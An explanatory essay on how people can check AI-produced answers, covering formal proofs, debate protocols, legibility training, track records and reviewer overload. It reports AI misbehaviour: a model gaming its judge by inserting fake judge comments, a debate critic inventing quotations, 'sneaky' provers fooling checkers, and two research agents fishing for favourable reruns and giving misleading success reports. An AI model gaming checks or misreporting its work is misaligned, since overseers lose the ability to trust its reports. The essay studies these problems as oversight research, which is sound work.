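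*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscript has 166 pages and the Lean proof has 616,000 lines. Gamburd wrote soon after the announcement that, as far as anyone had publicly said, no human had read the manuscript in full. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but found it very hard to follow, and one said that the paper "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

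Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since explained the construction in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), published in September, and *Part II* (2026), published in November. Later in November, they published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a complete proof that simplifies two main parts of OpenAI's argument. Simplifying a proof like this would be very difficult without following how it works, so at least two people have probably understood it well. Their work also provides a check that does not depend on Lean.

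### The specification gap

The difference between the statement a machine has verified and the one people meant is the specification gap. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, illustrate it with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Mathematicians stating Fermat's Last Theorem take the natural numbers to start at 1. If an AI system assumes that they start at 0, it can use 0³ + 0³ = 0³ to produce a formally correct proof that the theorem is false.

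This is an easy mistake to make in Lean, whose natural numbers include 0. Xena gives a version of the theorem in Lean code that looks right but has this flaw. Lean accepts the code as a meaningful statement because it checks whether proofs are correct and cannot check whether the statement is the one the author wanted. Anyone who knows the theorem would be suspicious of a one-line disproof. Nobody would have such a strong expectation about a new theorem, so a similar mistake might go unnoticed for longer.

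The gap matters more for software, where people usually want a program to be safe in general but can prove only particular properties. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error may cover only inputs up to a fixed size.

Suppose the proof covers only inputs of up to 1,000 bytes. It would still be far stronger than ordinary testing, because it would cover more inputs than any computer could ever try. But if the program set aside 1,024 bytes of memory and didn't check for longer inputs, every input within the proof's limit would be safe and an attacker could still crash the program with 1,025 bytes.

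A program without memory errors can still give wrong answers or reveal a password. Users need to know which of a program's properties have been verified, because they can't tell from the phrase "formally verified" alone.

Con-leche also has a specification gap. Its proof guarantees that it will not accept a contradiction, but a checker that rejected everything would meet the same standard. When Sutherland first tried the version of con-leche that came with Lean on the Riemann proof, it gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the code. A newer version supported that kind of definition and accepted the proof. A proof checker should err toward rejecting proofs, because wrongly accepting one could mislead everyone who relies on it, while wrongly rejecting one wastes time.

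### Where certificates run out

Some precise questions have a certificate for one answer but not for the other. Suppose an AI system is asked whether a delivery van can visit 200 addresses in under 500 kilometres. If it answers yes, it can show the route, and anyone can add up the distances. If it answers no, there may be no short way to confirm it. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every yes has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows how to provide equally short certificates for every no. The game in *The more the merrier?* had a similar problem, since there may be no short proof that a move wins.

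For other questions, a decisive test exists but comes too late, as with forecasts, or costs too much. A drug trial can show whether a treatment works, but a company cannot run one for every compound that an AI system suggests.

Many questions have no formal statement. The clinic manager can check that a rota covers every shift, but not that it is fair, unless the nurses first agree on what fairness means. Klowden and Tao point out that formal proofs leave out much of what mathematicians want to know, such as why an argument works and whether it applies elsewhere. Gamburd argues that AI developers have concentrated on mathematics because a proof checker can show at no cost whether a system has succeeded, while in most other fields they have to pay people to judge its answers.

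Even a perfect formal statement may describe the world badly. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, argues that when a bridge collapses, investigators need to ask what the engineers' model left out, and they cannot learn this from a valid proof about the model. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, although real fluids consist of molecules. OpenAI's proof therefore means that the equations stop describing water under some conditions, not that water can move infinitely fast. Working out what water would do under those conditions requires physics.

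Most practical answers mix parts people can check with parts they cannot. If an AI system recommends a drug, a computer can confirm that the system calculated the dose correctly for the patient's weight and that the drug is not on the patient's list of allergies. Neither check would reveal whether the patient has the disease the drug is meant to treat.

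## How can people judge answers for which there is no decisive test?

Someone who cannot test an answer directly can still question the system that gave it. Freivalds' test works because the system must give its answer before seeing the checker's random list. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, extend this idea to claims the checker cannot work out alone.

### Questions the system cannot predict

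Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and an AI system with a camera says that one is red and the other green. He hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The system can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but it can only guess if the balls are identical, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

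Everyday answers can rarely be checked with such efficient questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether an AI-written conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, then picks requirements at random and compares them with the records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, the organiser needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 100 would be quicker. Random questions save work only when a single error would make the answers to many of them wrong, as it does in Freivalds' test.

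People also make mistakes when they check. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, c the lowest chance that the person does so, and a the lowest chance that an honest system answers the question adequately. Zhang and colleagues show that after n such checks,

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ and chance of accepting a true one ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

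In their example, a person checks a matrix product either by multiplying the two matrices directly or by running five rounds of Freivalds' test, which takes the same total effort. They assume the person carries out each round correctly about 99% of the time but gets the full multiplication right only 94% of the time. With the five rounds, the person accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication. The person accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time with the five rounds, compared with 94% for the full multiplication.

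More rounds are not always better for a human checker. With the same reliability, a checker using 20 rounds would almost never accept a wrong product, but the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct one would fall to 69%. The comparison with direct multiplication also depends heavily on how difficult each task is assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, the chance that a checker using it would accept a wrong product fell to 3.4%, about the same as with the five rounds.

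### Finding one disputed step

Few people would know what to ask about an argument with a million steps. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, an AI safety method in which a second AI system looks for errors in the first system's argument and a person judges the dispute.

Suppose one system says that a million invoices add up to a certain total, and another system disagrees. The first has to give a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second system picks the one it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 halvings leave a single invoice, which the judge can read. The same method works for a million-step calculation, because the claim that all the steps are correct splits into two claims about 500,000 steps each.

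*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a call to a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

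A judge who is right about 90% of single steps would settle 90% of such disputes correctly, however long the argument. But this assumes that the argument splits into steps people can judge separately. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Debate also assumes that the critic is trying to win and can tell, at every split, which half contains the error.

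### Flaws that nobody can locate

The critic may be able to detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Suppose one system's argument is that a 250-digit number is prime because it has no factor between 2 and its square root. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor, so both systems may be able to determine that the claim is false. To locate the error, the critic would have to halve the range of possible factors about 415 times, each time picking a half that contains a factor. This is as hard as factoring the number and could take thousands of years of processor time.

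This is an obfuscated argument, meaning it contains a flaw that neither side can find. Here, the judge could run the fast test. Most arguments have no such test, so the judge sees only that the critic cannot point to a mistake, which would also happen if the argument were correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

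In the proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the critic, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It gains the size of the error if it is right about the direction and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The two repeat this process with the chosen claim, and a person judges the last one.

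Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it cannot locate. A prover that knew all ten claims were true would gain 0.1 every time.

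Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. Their result requires splitting each claim into only a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover also has to know whether each part is true, and its argument has to be stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so a 5% doubt about each study leaves at most a 20% doubt about the claim. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt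 about each step could leave no confidence in the conclusion. (The authors corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the original theorem.)

When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. It therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than for those that rest on a long chain of reasoning. Mathematical proofs are usually long chains, but a proof checker can test them better than the protocol can. An AI system's unusual argument about medicine or economics may also depend on every step, and those fields have no proof checker.

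### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to recognise correct solutions. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the small model accepted, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong ones that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful provers' solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky provers'. The same method can therefore also produce a model that is better at misleading people.

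It also lowers accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. If a model is rewarded only for solutions that are both correct and convincing to a small checker, it gets no reward for using a correct method that the checker cannot follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. This made solutions easier to follow without reducing the system's accuracy, although the researchers had not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

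A translator would be useful for strange reasoning because the solver could keep its own methods. But the translator must also preserve the solver's mistakes. If it turned a wrong argument into a plausible one, people would not be checking the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debate condition, two copies of the model each defended a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the baseline, one copy defended one statement, which could be the false one, and answered the person's questions.

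Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time after a debate. Judging from the percentages, 92 people judged debates and 80 had a single adviser, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Combining judgements helped more. When the researchers weighted the judges' votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked about a debate they had read.

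Debate's effect on AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. In another test, the researchers told the AI judges to start from a true or false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's.

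Carro and colleagues also tested panels of seven AI judges, who discussed each debate after reading it. During the discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical copies. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the panels of copies, but less often in the mixed panels. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

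### A critic has to be better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows the change from a baseline without a critic, using a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

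| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

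The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on an AI critic, a team could test whether both conditions hold on cases with known answers.

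A judge does not need to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and still benefited from the critic. An objection often gives the judge a smaller task, such as running a program on one input where it supposedly fails. Rebuttals after the first critique added no further gain. In the programming tests, a second adviser that proposed and defended its own answer did not help as much as the critic in the pair where the critic had worked.

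### When models learn to persuade the judge

A judge may do well at first but get worse as the system learns which answers the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

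Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge. These comments were in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. With a critic trained alongside it, the model reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

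The stability matters more than the two extra points. When nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned tricks. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. Letting the model reply in a further round made the weakened judge more reliable, whereas replies added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who did not train the models to win.

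Kenton and colleagues caution that judges may find it much harder to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones when there is no objective answer. Debate is more likely to work when the final disagreement is about something the judge can look up, calculate or observe.

### Trusting a good record

People trust weather forecasters and surgeons partly because of their past results, and they can judge an AI system the same way. If a system was right in all 300 cases that were later resolved, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, whether or not anyone understands its reasoning. But this holds only for new cases of the same kind. The 300 successes may be weak evidence about a problem unlike those cases, especially since AI systems can fail unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs.

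Records also tend to over-represent questions that resolve quickly. By the time slower questions resolve, a newer model may have replaced the one that answered them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point about benchmarks for AI research, which mostly contain narrow tasks with easily verified results. Success on those tasks does not show that a system can choose a worthwhile question or interpret an ambiguous result.

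The record may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, investigated why a general-purpose AI agent scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on airline customer-service tasks. In about half of its attempts, the general agent ended the conversation in a way that did not trigger the grading program, so those attempts counted as failures. The gap closed when they were graded.

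A model's record is a better guide to how it will do on new problems if the past problems were also new to it when it attempted them. Researchers can arrange this by testing the model on a discovery that people made after its training data ends. The model does not have to use the same method as those people, as long as researchers can compare the results.

### Getting the same answer twice

A second system can try the problem without seeing the first system's answer. If both arrive at the same unusual number, that may be strong evidence that it is right. Suppose each has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the other, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers. When the two agree, they are right about 98% of the time. But if two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, as they did for pairs of language models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the systems would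 be right only about 43% of the time when they agreed.

The second system should therefore come from a different developer and, where possible, use different data and methods. Two models that rely on the same faulty measurement will agree because they share its error. Agreement is also weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers always match.

For a problem unlike earlier ones, the second system may find no answer, but that would be only weak evidence against the first system's answer. Specialists worked on Erdős problem 1196 for decades without finding the correct proof that GPT-5.4 Pro produced. The more unusual an answer is, the less likely a dissimilar system is to find it independently. Giving the second system a hint makes success more likely but the agreement less independent. It may be more useful to ask it to derive from the answer a consequence that people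 can observe.

### Running the experiment

A real-world trial can test an answer without relying on anyone's opinion of the reasoning, even for a completely new kind of problem. But it measures only certain outcomes, in certain conditions, for a limited time. If a new treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a 300-patient trial will be seriously harmed by it. People can estimate the chance of missing a harm in advance if they know which harm to look for, but with an unfamiliar treatment they may not know. Some decisions, such as a change to a country's constitution, can't be tested in a small trial first.

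When people can run a trial, reading about it is not an adequate substitute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a study in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

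On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It made training much slower, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Yet both models' reports implied that they had succeeded.

Both models had rerun almost identical experiments and benefited from random variation. If a method has no effect and the results of individual runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its own in its report. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on earlier work.

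Owen and Bye write that the descriptions of the methods were not directly untrue, so a careful reader could have checked each sentence and still been misled. The reruns were visible in the models' logs, and a fresh run of a useless method would, on average, show no gain. A group that receives an AI-written research report should therefore ask for the code and a record of every run, including the failures, and should repeat the main experiment.

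The problem extends beyond one study. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on an assessment of 135 papers by AI agents. The researchers found integrity problems in 114, and none of the 135 met all the criteria scientists had set. According to the report, the results show the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### Reviewers run out of time

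All these methods need people's attention, and AI systems can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 code changes proposed between January 2024 and April 2026 by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to use AI to double their output. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The number of changes per reviewer also doubled, so reviewers working the same hours as before would have had half as long for each change, and the additional changes were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did.

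He and colleagues studied one company, where developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But any team that adopts AI for research or analysis could face the same shortage.

AI critics can help reviewers decide which reports to check. Suppose a team receives 40 AI-written reports a week, four of which are misleading, and has time to repeat the experiments in five. If it chooses the five at random, it will catch an average of one misleading report every two weeks. If a critic flags eight reports, including three of the four misleading ones, and the team chooses its five at random from those eight, it will catch an average of almost two a week.

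The team should still choose some reports at random. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar mixture of random and chosen questions, because only the random ones give a guarantee that does not depend on knowing where to look. If the team repeated four flagged reports and one unflagged report each week, it would catch about 1.5 misleading ones, slightly fewer than before. Over a year, though, it would probably also find one or two that the critic had missed, containing mistakes that neither the critic nor the reviewers had learned to look for.

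## Is a verified answer that nobody understands worth as much?

A proof checker can confirm a theorem even if no person has followed the proof. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about what such a result is worth. The argument began when mathematicians used a computer program far simpler than today's AI systems to solve a map-colouring problem.

### The four-colour theorem

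In 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour the counties of England so that no two neighbours matched. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. They listed 1,834 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. A computer then ran for more than a month to show that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. Appel and Haken later wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed" by its use of computers. Gamburd quotes Haken as saying two years after the proof that the computer could also print the proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

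A proof is surveyable if a person can take in the whole argument. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) explains that Ludwig Wittgenstein linked surveyability to being able to recognise whether somebody has reproduced the same proof. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which no one could survey, changed what counts as a proof. Duede and Davey (2024) set out the reasoning in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Anyone who believes the theorem because of the computer's output is assuming that carefully written programs reliably give true results. People can learn that only from experience with computers, so their knowledge of the theorem is empirical, like the result of a laboratory experiment.

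Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematics had always been partly empirical, so the computer had not changed anything fundamental. Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning can use it without first testing their memory. Their grounds for the lemma are the reasoning they remember, although they would have to withdraw the lemma if the memory turned out to be false. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning and they knew what it was doing at every stage.

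Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right would be a good reason to believe the genius, but only the same kind of reason we have to believe a weather forecaster with a good record. Duede and Davey say language models are in the same position as the genius. But they think people can still gain full mathematical knowledge from a model if it writes a formal proof and a program that people understand checks each step. On this view, nobody needs to understand the model or even be able to read the proof.

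The two sides disagree more about how to classify the knowledge than about practice. Both accept that people know the four-colour theorem, and both would withdraw that claim if the computer had malfunctioned. A bug in Lean's kernel once let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Tymoczko could have called this evidence about an instrument, and Burge could have compared it to a reason to doubt one's memory, but both would have wanted the bug fixed. Mathematicians have also developed routines for computer proofs since 1976. Klowden and Tao mention publishing code that others can rerun, separating the computed parts from the conceptual ones, and adding data that should agree with the results if the calculation is right.

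These routines address reliability but do not explain why four colours are enough. In 1998, Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

### Opaque tools

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque if a scientist cannot know everything about it that matters for justifying claims based on it. Neural networks are opaque in this sense. Anyone with access to a network can print all its numbers, but usually nobody can say what rules they implement.

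Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a model's opacity is often harmless, because scientists can use the model to find an idea and then justify the idea by other means. Philosophers call these two stages the context of discovery and the context of justification. Duede's example comes from knot theory, the study of closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric and algebraic properties were connected but did not know how. They trained a network to predict one algebraic property, a number called the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the two kinds of property were probably connected.

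The mathematicians then measured how much each input affected the predictions and found that three mattered most. These led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope, which they used to formulate a conjecture. They eventually proved a theorem connecting the two kinds of property. The proof does not mention the network, so it would be valid even if the network's predictions had been right by luck.

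Opacity matters more when scientists treat the model's output as the finding itself, as in Duede's example of protein structure prediction. Suppose a network that has never classified a map incorrectly classifies all of Appel and Haken's arrangements as harmless. Duede and Davey would accept this as strong evidence for the four-colour theorem but not as a proof.

Duede's argument is about the opacity of the tool that found the answer, but the answer itself can also be opaque. Experts can follow GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for Erdős problem 1196 from start to finish, even though the model is opaque. The knot theorem is also clear to specialists. By contrast, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the argument had been checked but people could not yet explain it.

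### What people can do with an explanation

Park uses a sum to show the difference between checking and understanding. Anyone can confirm that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. But if they write the list out and then write it backwards underneath, they get 100 columns that each add up to 101, so the answer is half of 10,100. Somebody who has seen this can work out in seconds that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, while somebody who only checked the first sum has to start adding again.

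An explanation also makes a result easier to repair. Klowden and Tao point out that one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation. If the proof has a clear strategy for each main difficulty, mathematicians can often fix such an error without changing the approach. With only a long list of steps, they may not know which later steps can be saved.

People who understand an answer are also more likely to notice that they asked the wrong question. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system for the schedule with the lowest average delay per delivered parcel, and gets one with a valid proof that no schedule does better. The schedule might achieve this by never delivering to the most distant addresses. The proof would still pass a proof checker, but anyone who worked out why the schedule scored so well would see the problem.

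Understanding one answer helps people judge the next. Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", their impression of whether it is convincing before they check the details. AI systems trained only to produce formally correct proofs may write "odorless" ones, which pass every check but give little insight into the wider subject.

Even a rough sense of which proposals are promising can save a lot of work. In the earlier screening example, 32% of the proposals that passed the check were good. If reviewers could first discard half of the bad proposals at a glance without losing any good ones, they would check about 52 proposals instead of 100, and 49% of those that passed would be good. But experts' impressions can be wrong. Specialists missed the step that solved problem 1196 because of their sense of how to approach it.

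An unexplained result may also attract fewer people to its subject. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports Tao's observation that problems solved by AI now lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations, partly because the people who prompted the systems cannot answer questions or give talks about the results. It also quotes the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, who wrote that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

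### Using a result before anyone can explain it

The opposing view is that a checked result is useful immediately and people can explain it later. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Mathematicians can also build on a theorem without understanding its proof. Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but could guarantee that it was always right only if a general form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. That form now has a verified proof, so the guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands the proof.

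Gamburd accepts that a verified result nobody understands is certain, but denies that certainty was ever the main purpose of mathematics. Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. For about three centuries, with a few disputed exceptions, mathematicians got both at once because a person had to understand a proof to check it. Gamburd thinks the turning point will come when mathematicians publish a certified result they cannot understand, give it a prize and build on it. They would then be accepting it on authority, as medieval Christians accepted articles of faith.

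One reply is that mathematicians already use many theorems whose proofs they have never read. Gamburd answers that this is like accepting a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could ask to see the proof and understand it. Nobody could do this with a proof that is too long or too strange for any person to follow.

This distinction is useful, but it is hard to tell in advance which kind of proof one has. Gamburd's main example was the Navier–Stokes proof, which Lei and Ren explained and simplified within three months. The much shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared five days after the first. The length of a machine's first proof is therefore a poor guide to whether people will ever understand the result.

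Gamburd also says that mathematicians would be relying on the authority of Lean and of the company that owns the AI system. They do have to trust Lean or another checker, but they don't have to trust the company if they can run independent checkers on the published proof, as several people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Understanding can come long after a proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that, fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, mathematicians revisiting the theorem have gained important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that represent maps. Explaining a proof also takes skilled people, who may get less credit for it than for a new theorem. Park proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions for mathematicians who would simplify important machine proofs and extract their ideas. AI systems could also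 help, since they can suggest alternative explanations as well as proofs.

### Gowers's and Sarnak's tests

Gamburd discusses two tests of how far machine mathematics has come, one from Timothy Gowers and one from Peter Sarnak. In August 2026, Gowers observed that most of AI's successes so far were counterexamples, which the systems found by using wide knowledge and trying approaches that people would have thought unlikely to work. He wanted to see theorems proved by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

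The proof for problem 1196 arguably passes Gowers's test, since its central step had not occurred to specialists and Lichtman thought the argument belonged in Erdős's imaginary book. But experts had to rework the raw version before anyone could see how natural it was, so a proof can fail the test just because nobody has explained it yet.

Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test" is named after a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It would give a system no outside data or theory and ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. This conjecture, from 1916, concerns a sequence of whole numbers that begins 1, −24, 252, −1472. It says that for every prime p, the number in position p is no larger in size than

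2p^(11/2).

Pierre Deligne completed a proof in the 1970s using theories that others had spent decades building. Sarnak expects a system without access to such theories to fail, because theories let mathematicians understand and communicate ideas. If such a system succeeded, Sarnak says, people would know that important statements were true without knowing why, and "we will have to rethink what mathematics is".

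The recent proofs do not settle this, since the systems that found them had learned from human mathematics. The test is also of little use for judging how useful a proof is to people, because a system could reinvent everything from nothing and still write an unreadable proof. It is more relevant to what would happen if people stopped trying to understand machine proofs. If AI systems depend on theories that people build, a decline in human understanding would eventually slow the systems too. If they can build their own theories, progress could continue without people, who would have more and more to catch up on.

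### What Go players learned

Go players have been learning from superhuman machines since AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it would have chosen instead. The player's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 51% chance when KataGo's gave 54% scored 97.

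The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence that had not appeared in any earlier game. The table shows average move quality in points relative to the other moves played before superhuman AI, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

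| Moves | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves went from clearly worse than the others to almost as good. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that novelty caused the general improvement. By their definition, each game has only one novel move, so the extra 0.51 points on that move added only about 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. However, every position after a novel move is also new, so the definition probably understates how often players had to think for themselves.

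Memorising the programs' moves doesn't seem to explain all of the players' improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved too. Play also improved after move 20, when 99% of games had left known sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Copying still seems to have been part of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a similar program. None of these tests would rule out that players copied general patterns and used them in positions where they had never seen the program play.

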